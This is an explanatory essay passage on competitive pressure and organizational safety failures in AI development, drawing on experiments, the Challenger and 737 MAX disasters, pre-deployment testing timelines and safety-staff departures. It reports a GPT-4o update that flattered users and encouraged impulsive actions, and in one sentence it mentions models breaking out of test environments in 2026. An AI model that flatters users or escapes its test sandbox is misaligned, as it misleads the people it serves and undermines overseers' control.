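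Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the results need repeating in a new experiment. The effect of the rival's last move is also hard to isolate, since the rival may have been responding to the player's earlier choices. In a model that accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the effect is about half as large and falls just short of statistical significance. Still, people also copy their opponents in many other repeated games, which makes this finding easier to believe than the one about falling behind.

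The experiment cannot show how much risk the competition caused, because it had no comparison group of people playing without a rival. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of at most £5, and a setback harmed only the player who had it. A real developer has far more to lose, which might make it more careful than these players, but it can also impose much of the damage on other people.

### The same race with language models

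Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Each model played against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs and risk levels. The main comparison covers the first five rounds, with 60 players from each of seven models and 340 people from the earlier experiment.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human rate of 56 percent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Some people almost always chose Safe and others almost always chose Unsafe, but players from the same model tended to behave alike. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and found all eleven among people but only two among Claude Opus 5 players.

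A model can also play differently from people even when its average is similar to theirs. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, but it was of little use for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

Some models responded to the size of the risk much more than people had. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and Safe at the highest. Its policy is good against a copy of itself, since two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones at a maximum risk of 10 percent and far less at 90 percent. We can infer little from it about how the model would treat a rival that behaved differently.

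Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers described the company's executive to the models in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitude to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. The two results are not directly comparable, because nobody told the human players how bold to be.

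It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent of the time. When they gave it the arithmetic for the current round, it chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent, although the margins of error overlap. Larger models may understand the game better.

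These results are a reason to be careful about letting AI decide whether to take a risky step in development. A company that did so would still make much of the decision itself, by choosing the model and writing its instructions. A sentence in those instructions about the company's appetite for risk could affect the decision more than the evidence. If several developers relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistake, whereas a group of people would probably include someone who disagreed.

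### When the most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement creates its own dangers when anyone can act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take a step that will affect everybody. All of these people want what is best for everyone, but they judge the step separately and sometimes get it wrong. A harmful step will happen if just one of them mistakenly takes it, however many others decide against it. The resulting tendency for groups to take too many harmful steps, called the unilateralist's curse, does not depend on greed or a desire to win.

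If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of making this mistake and going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. With ten equally careful developers, it is about 89 percent.

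Real developers read the same research and may have the same blind spots, so their errors are not independent. The following figures use invented probabilities to show how much this matters and how often a majority of the five would wrongly approve the step.

| How the five developers judge a harmful step | At least one goes ahead | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence, each wrong 20% of the time | 67% | 6% |
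| Partly shared evidence | 56% | 12% |
| One shared test, wrong 20% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Separate evidence and shared optimism, each wrong 40% of the time | 92% | 32% |

When developers share some of their evidence, half of harmful steps look deceptively safe to everyone, and each developer has a 35 percent chance of misjudging them. The other half look dangerous, and that chance is 5 percent. Sharing evidence makes it less likely that any developer goes ahead wrongly, but if all five rely on a single test and it fails, none of them will object. If each runs its own test and all accept a majority vote, the risk falls from 67 to 6 percent. Voting offers less protection when developers tend to make the same mistakes, and if each were wrong more than half the time, the majority would be wrong more often than a developer chosen at random.

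Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information and voting where possible. When that isn't possible, each person can require stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples with four people, each should go ahead only if they estimate that the step is better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the usual error in such estimates. A developer who is the only one willing to take a step should consider why the others declined.

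When everyone must agree to an action, the curse instead makes good actions more likely to be blocked. If each of five developers has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a worthwhile pause, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 67 percent.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that scholars were once too deferential, so a tendency to act alone may have been useful then even if it isn't now.

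*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes the more practical objection that institutions often catch mistakes before they do much harm. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because later trials will look for them. Entrepreneurs can also pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that work. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. OpenAI's July test, which needed no permit, fits this description fairly well.

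Developers may also hurry because they trust nobody else to act responsibly, as Coxon said of his former colleagues at Anthropic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this "benevolent preemption" and treats it as a version of the unilateralist's curse. It differs from the original curse, in which a step is equally good or bad no matter who takes it.

Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned in a similar way. In 1939 he realized that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

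### Estimates that suit the person making them

The 20 percent chance of error in these examples comes from honest mistakes. People who stand to gain from a risky step may also find it easier to believe the step is safe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A large prize could give several developers the same reason for optimism.

Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) provide some of the best experimental evidence in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*. They recruited 286 people in Berlin. In each round, investors received €8 and saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, which was too short to count them. The investors then estimated the chance that there were more red dots than blue and decided how much to invest. The investment earned 75 percent if there were more red dots and failed otherwise.

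In an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and colleagues, either the investor bore the whole loss from a failure or an anonymous stranger bore three-quarters of it. When a stranger shared the loss, investors put in 43 percent of their money on average instead of 29 percent. They also put the chance of success at 49.9 percent instead of 44.8 percent, although the grids they judged it from contained the same numbers of red dots. The researchers attribute about a third of the extra investment to this optimism, which was no weaker in sessions that paid people for accurate estimates.

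Investors seem to have become optimistic because they wanted to think well of themselves. When they bore only a quarter of the loss and nobody suffered the rest, their estimates of the chance of success did not rise, and they invested less than when a stranger would suffer. But when the researchers told people the exact odds, concern for others restrained them, and they invested less if a failure would harm someone else. People who had to guess the odds, as AI developers do, could ease their conscience by overestimating the chance of success.

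The effect was about five percentage points, and it did not clearly make the estimates worse. Half of the grids signaled success, so investors who put the average chance at 49.9 percent were closer to the truth than those who put it at 44.8 percent. The experiment shows that people's interests can change their estimates, but the change may make someone who starts out too pessimistic more accurate.

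*Motivated Risk Assessments* (Islam, 2021) found a similar effect outside the laboratory, a prediction registered in advance. In March 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, young adults in southern Sweden received vouchers for a local café worth either $2 or $12. People with the larger voucher were 40 percentage points more likely to use it. Over the next 15 days, as infections rose, people with the small voucher came to see café visits as more dangerous, while those with the large one came to see them as less dangerous.

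Those who used their vouchers had lowered their estimates before they went, so a pleasant visit could not have changed their minds. They mainly played down the risk to other people, which is harder to judge than the risk to oneself. People with the larger voucher also tended to remember their earlier estimates as lower than they had been. Informing people about the dangers of Covid-19 did not noticeably reduce the effect. A developer could guard against the memory problem by recording, before it trains a model, which test results would make it stop.

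People do not always believe what suits them. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* describes a game in which players could take an opponent's money to prevent the opponent from harming them later. Thinking badly of their opponents would have helped players justify taking the money, but their estimates of the opponents' intentions were no more cynical than those of neutral observers. This is some evidence against the idea that developers exaggerate their rivals' recklessness to excuse their own. Some developers also publicly give high odds of disaster, which is hard to explain if self-interest simply makes them play down the danger.

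None of these experiments on motivated reasoning involved a race. A race should strengthen the motive for optimism by making delay more expensive, but that is an inference. The sums at stake were also tiny compared with those in AI. A larger reward might produce more self-deception, or it might make people check their estimates more carefully.

Companies also make important decisions through committees, and *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups* reports that groups often make different decisions about risk than their members would alone. A committee could correct one manager's wishful thinking, particularly if some members gain nothing from going ahead. But Minson and Mueller found in *The cost of collaboration* that pairs of people making numerical estimates together gave less weight to outside opinions than individuals did. If the same is true of committees deciding whether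 to release a model, outside evaluators may find a committee harder to persuade than a single manager. Committees also meet repeatedly, and their members may gradually get used to a danger, which an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot show.

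## How warnings lose force inside a company

After a disaster, outsiders often assume that someone in the company compared the cost of precautions with the likely damage and decided to take the chance. Researchers call such a company an amoral calculator, meaning one that knowingly breaks safety norms when it expects to gain more than it will lose. Most companies in economists' models of AI races behave this way.

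The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a different explanation by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from safety rules because it has not yet caused a disaster. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply her idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and stress that it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers who approved Challenger's launch were competent, experienced and sincerely convinced that it was safe.

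A larger fine should deter a company that knowingly weighs the danger against the cost of avoiding it, but it will do much less to deter managers who don't think they are taking a serious risk, so it matters which explanation is right. Records from before a disaster are the best evidence for telling the two apart. A calculating company would have estimates comparing the danger with the cost of avoiding it, and a reason to hide them from regulators. Staff who had normalized the danger would have written openly about it and their reasons for accepting it, and they would have accepted a little more danger after each uneventful trial. Normalization also takes time, so it can't explain a bad decision about a danger that is new to the company. Both can happen in the same case, since executives may calculate while their engineers get used to the problem.

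Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research on how organizations fail:

- **Production pressure** makes safety checks look like obstacles, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from past success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps information from those who could act on it. Nobody has to hide anything, because the division of labor and the layers of management are enough.
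- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens as regulators come to trust and cooperate with the industry they are supposed to check.

### Challenger's seals

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA. The forecast for the next morning was below freezing, and they feared the O-rings, the seals in the boosters, could fail in the cold. They argued against launching but were overruled. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

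Engineers had worried about the seals for years. They openly documented erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, according to Barkett and colleagues, who draw on Vaughan's 1996 book and the presidential commission's report. Each time a shuttle came back safely, people took the flight as further evidence that the erosion was tolerable. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and the pressure to keep to it reversed the burden of proof, so that by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers had one evening to show this for a temperature at which no shuttle had ever launched.

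A clean record is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it feels. Barkett and colleagues go a little too far when they call it logically invalid to infer safety from the absence of disaster. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. The chance of such a record would be 79 percent if each flight had a 1 percent chance of disaster, and 38 percent if each had a 4 percent chance. Twenty-four safe flights therefore favor the lower figure by only about two to one. They are also weak evidence about a launch in freezing weather. And on some of those flights the O-rings eroded, which they were not supposed to do at all, so NASA counted some near misses as successes.

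The open records suggest that managers gradually came to see the problems with the seals as normal, rather than making a calculated decision to accept the risk. This explains the years before the teleconference better than the teleconference itself, when managers heard an explicit objection from people who knew the seals well. But it still explains why they gave the objection so little weight.

Challenger also complicates the argument about commercial incentives. NASA is a government agency and was not racing a competitor to market, but its schedule and reputation were enough to create production pressure.

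Barkett and colleagues use the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example of structural secrecy. Operators there could not treat every fault as a crisis, so they routinely dealt with minor ones informally, without reporting them. People at the plant had information that mattered for safety, but it did not reach anyone with the authority and knowledge to use it.

### Boeing and its regulator

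Competition played a much clearer role in the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying it was faster and cheaper. If regulators certified the result as a variant of the old 737, airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

The new version had larger engines, which changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and judged acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not override it in time.

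The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such problems, but Boeing employees acting as its authorized representatives did much of the safety analysis. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing where it should have checked independently. According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee, which Barkett and colleagues cite, FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification.

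Barkett and colleagues treat the 737 MAX as a case of normalization, but parts of it look more like calculation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues write in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's performance on the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence of safety. The version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways, and pilots did not hear about the differences. This suggests that a commercial decision set the limits within which engineers made a series of compromises that each seemed reasonable to them, though it does not prove that anyone at Boeing put a price on a crash.

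Kroll and colleagues reach a broader conclusion from disasters often seen as freak accidents, which also include Chernobyl, Fukushima and the chemical leak at Bhopal. The risks were well known beforehand, but organizations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. In the 1980s, for instance, a hospital radiation machine called the Therac-25 killed or injured several patients. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they discounted reports of incidents.

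"Known beforehand" can mean several things, though. Kroll and colleagues write that some people, scattered across NASA's teams and contractors, knew how Challenger's seals might fail, which is different from the whole organization knowing. They also describe a healthcare model whose developers were explicitly worried about bias but missed the particular form it took. The developers used a patient's past costs to measure how ill the patient was, and didn't see that Black patients in the United States cost less at the same level of illness because they get less care.

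Kroll and colleagues reject talk of "existential risk" from AI because they think it draws attention away from failures in real systems. Their findings still matter to people who worry about extinction, since a company that can't act on small warnings is unlikely to act on large ones.

### An update that users liked

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are already present in AI companies, where a safety test can delay a product and each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. "Erosion" may be the wrong word for oversight, though, because frontier developers have mostly written and enforced their own safety policies from the start, whereas the FAA had once been a fairly independent check on Boeing. Departures from normal safety practice are also hard to identify in AI because the industry has hardly established what normal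 practice is.

One of the best-documented cases is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and found that it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some of them for deeply personal advice.

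OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behavior, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff then talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some of them said that it felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of these subjective impressions. It went ahead with the launch, which it later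 described as "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule what he called "vibe checks". The user trial was particularly poor evidence because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn more of them. A model that flatters people ought to do well in such a trial because people tend to like it.

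OpenAI took a favorable user trial as a reason to discount its testers' unease about an update, but the result could have been a small reason to believe them. As an example with invented figures, suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10 to 25 percent. If users like 90 percent of the sycophantic updates and 70 percent of the others, a favorable trial should raise the chance again, to 30 percent.

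There was also some structural secrecy at OpenAI. People there had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research had not become part of the launch process, which had no specific test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

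OpenAI seems to have trusted numbers over judgment in this case. This does not look like an amoral calculation, because nothing suggests that anyone expected the harm and accepted it. It is not a typical case of normalization either, since OpenAI describes a single decision and not a limit that it loosened repeatedly. OpenAI's account doesn't blame a deadline or a competitor, though a company would have little reason to volunteer that.

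OpenAI also corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to treat problems with behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. This shifts some of the burden of proof back to the people who want to launch. But a quick reversal works only if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice and the company can withdraw the model.

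### How long testers get

Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its models, down from months. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", City AM reported in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

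Public records of outside testing tell a less simple story. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors, and companies often don't disclose the length of testing at all. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
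|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
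| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Different testers look for different things, so it is fairest to compare one tester's access over time. METR's testing periods with OpenAI's models became longer during 2025, and METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The British institute's testing periods with Anthropic's models became shorter. None of these recent periods clearly reaches the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most severe risks.

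Some tests take time to design, so a shorter testing period can be worse, though automation may make up for lost time by letting testers do more in a day. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators with longer access can build tests for a particular model, repeat them and fix errors. With less time and access, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. But longer periods take up developers' staff time and can interfere with release schedules, so production pressure can directly weaken the tests.

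Apollo Research, a safety lab, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one. The company had no warning from Apollo to ignore, because Apollo did not have time to find out whether one was needed.

Both companies have since begun to work more with outside evaluators. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about how independent these evaluators are and how good the science is. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can gradually develop the kind of relationship the FAA had with Boeing.

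### Those who leave

Employees who think that nobody is listening sometimes resign publicly. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety, which he thought had come second to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, said that the safety team constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Axios reported that a researcher left OpenAI the same week, citing ethical concerns.

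Some departures that look similar have more to do with openness with the public than with the safety of a model. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, left OpenAI amid claims that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing bad news from its economic research, such as how many jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said that it had expanded this work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

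Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the most informative, partly because he gave up equity to leave. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is good evidence that he was afraid and that the race put pressure on people, but not that Anthropic had overridden a particular warning.

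People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of staff. The most worried have the most reason to leave, those who are content stay, and journalists have more reason to write about a protest resignation than about a researcher who leaves quietly for a better job. There is also a bias in the other direction, because staff with valuable shares have a good reason to keep quiet, and the most worried employees may think they can do more good by staying.

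Statements from people who stayed help to correct for this. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

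If Marks is right, neither explanation describes Anthropic well. Under structural secrecy, the people at the bottom worry and those at the top don't hear about it, but he describes the reverse. Nor have people who publicly say that their work might kill everyone come to see the danger as normal. Like the amoral calculator, they go ahead knowing the danger, but they believe they are reducing the risk. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing was, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same. They admit that this claim is hard to verify.

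Concern about unreleased models was also widespread at OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described staff who no longer believed some of these models could ever be released safely. The companies had not released the models, so these warnings had not yet failed.

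Companies also have to decide where the people who assess risk should work. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and assigned its subjects to senior staff in separate teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had made only one leadership change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

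Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report through a structure that is insulated from release schedules and can halt a launch. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who work beside the engineers will probably hear about problems sooner, but they will also feel more pressure to ship. A company could place specialists in the engineering teams and give somebody else the power to stop a launch.

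### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose details or connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

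The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. They also gave an account of each case:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
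- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, she had received the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes that the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

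*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 9 response that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this dispute while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. It may have good reasons for secrecy, and a developer that lets evaluators see its unreleased models needs to trust the employees who deal with those evaluators. Employees whose job is to share sensitive material with outsiders also have more chances to break the rules on sharing it, so they could be overrepresented among those dismissed even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly. The Information reported an earlier case in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, over alleged leaks.

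The dismissals' effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, their former colleagues have to guess what is allowed. Careful employees will then say less to evaluators and perhaps to managers. The letter asks OpenAI to set out what staff may share and with whom, which could reduce this effect without publishing confidential evidence. The three also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access, and their account will become more believable if it does.

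### Warnings that proved wrong

Investigators examined Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX thoroughly because all three ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose the cases for those records and say they show how the mechanisms work, not how often the mechanisms lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But managers often override warnings without any disaster, and few people write about those decisions.

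The number of warnings a company overrides can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, two companies each receive 100 warnings, of which five are right, and each overrides 80. The totals are the same even though managers at one company can't tell good warnings from bad ones, while those at the other judge them well.

| | Right warnings overridden (of 5) | Wrong warnings overridden (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
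| Managers who can't tell | 4 | 76 |
| Managers who judge well | 1 | 79 |

Suppose every correct warning that managers override leads to a disaster. The company with poor judgment then has four disasters and the other has one. Investigators will find an ignored warning behind every disaster at both companies, so Kroll and colleagues' finding that organizations knew the risks beforehand would be true of both and could not show which one was badly run.

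Warnings that managers heed are even harder to judge, because the disaster they were meant to prevent does not happen. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has also halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Those decisions belong in the count, but nobody can be sure how much harm they prevented.

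A fair count would have to start before anyone knew the outcome. Companies would record each serious objection when an employee raised it, along with the specific harm the employee expected, the decision, the reasons for it and who made it. Barkett and colleagues recommend something close to this, including a written reply to every safety objection. Independent reviewers could later examine a random sample of the objections, whether or not managers had heeded them. Where a company had delayed a model, further tests could sometimes show whether the concern was justified.

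Even a complete count of overridden warnings would not show that competition was to blame. Researchers would also need to know whether managers override more warnings when a rival is about to release a model, or at companies under more commercial pressure. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test using the public revisions of companies' safety policies. The revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if companies are normalizing danger. OpenAI's 2025 clause that lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a risky model fits the second pattern, but it is a single example chosen for its wording, so it does not show how companies usually revise their policies.

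The count would also have to include objections that employees considered raising and didn't. Confidential surveys could uncover some of them, as could anonymous reporting, which American aviation already uses for safety problems. If the count left these objections out, a company whose staff were afraid to object might appear to heed almost every warning it received.

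## How serious failures happen without anyone intending them

A company that heeds every warning can still have an accident that nobody anticipated. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce such accidents however well people run them. In what he called system accidents, several small failures, none serious alone, interact in a way that neither the designers nor the operators foresaw.

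### Complexity, coupling and Three Mile Island

Perrow thought that system accidents are likely when a technology has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways people did not plan and cannot quickly understand. In a chemical plant, for example, a leak in one pipe may heat a tank that belongs to a different process, and the staff may see only a puzzling temperature reading. On an assembly line, by contrast, when one machine stops, everyone can see why the next one is idle.

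The other property is tight coupling, meaning there is little slack. Each step quickly triggers the next, and nobody can pause the process to think. Perrow's example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university, where a muddle in one department can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its managers face conflicting demands. They need people on the spot who are free to improvise because the plant is complex, but they also need drilled responses under central control because it is tightly coupled.

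Safeguards can make the problem worse because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty in 190. Safeguards may also share a weakness. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a single fault, such as a power cut, also disables both one time in 1,000, the combined risk is about 11 in 10,000. A third safeguard on the same power supply barely reduces that risk, although an engineer who assumed independence would calculate one in a million.

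A safeguard can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the builders had added as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the fuel melted as a result.

Three Mile Island is Perrow's main example. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, probably after a test two days earlier. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. In the control room, the light for that valve went out, so the operators thought it had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. The plant's owner had added the light about a year earlier, after an incident with the same valve.

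Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. Investigators criticized the operators, but Perrow replied that their actions made sense given what their instruments showed.

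The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later disputed that Three Mile Island was a system accident. In 1977, 18 months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. If Hopkins is right, the combination of faults was foreseeable, and better management could have prevented the meltdown. Both views may be partly true, because the operators could hardly have worked out what was happening that morning, but the company had time to warn them beforehand.

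### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organizations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations. Their main cases were Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a California electric utility with a nuclear plant.

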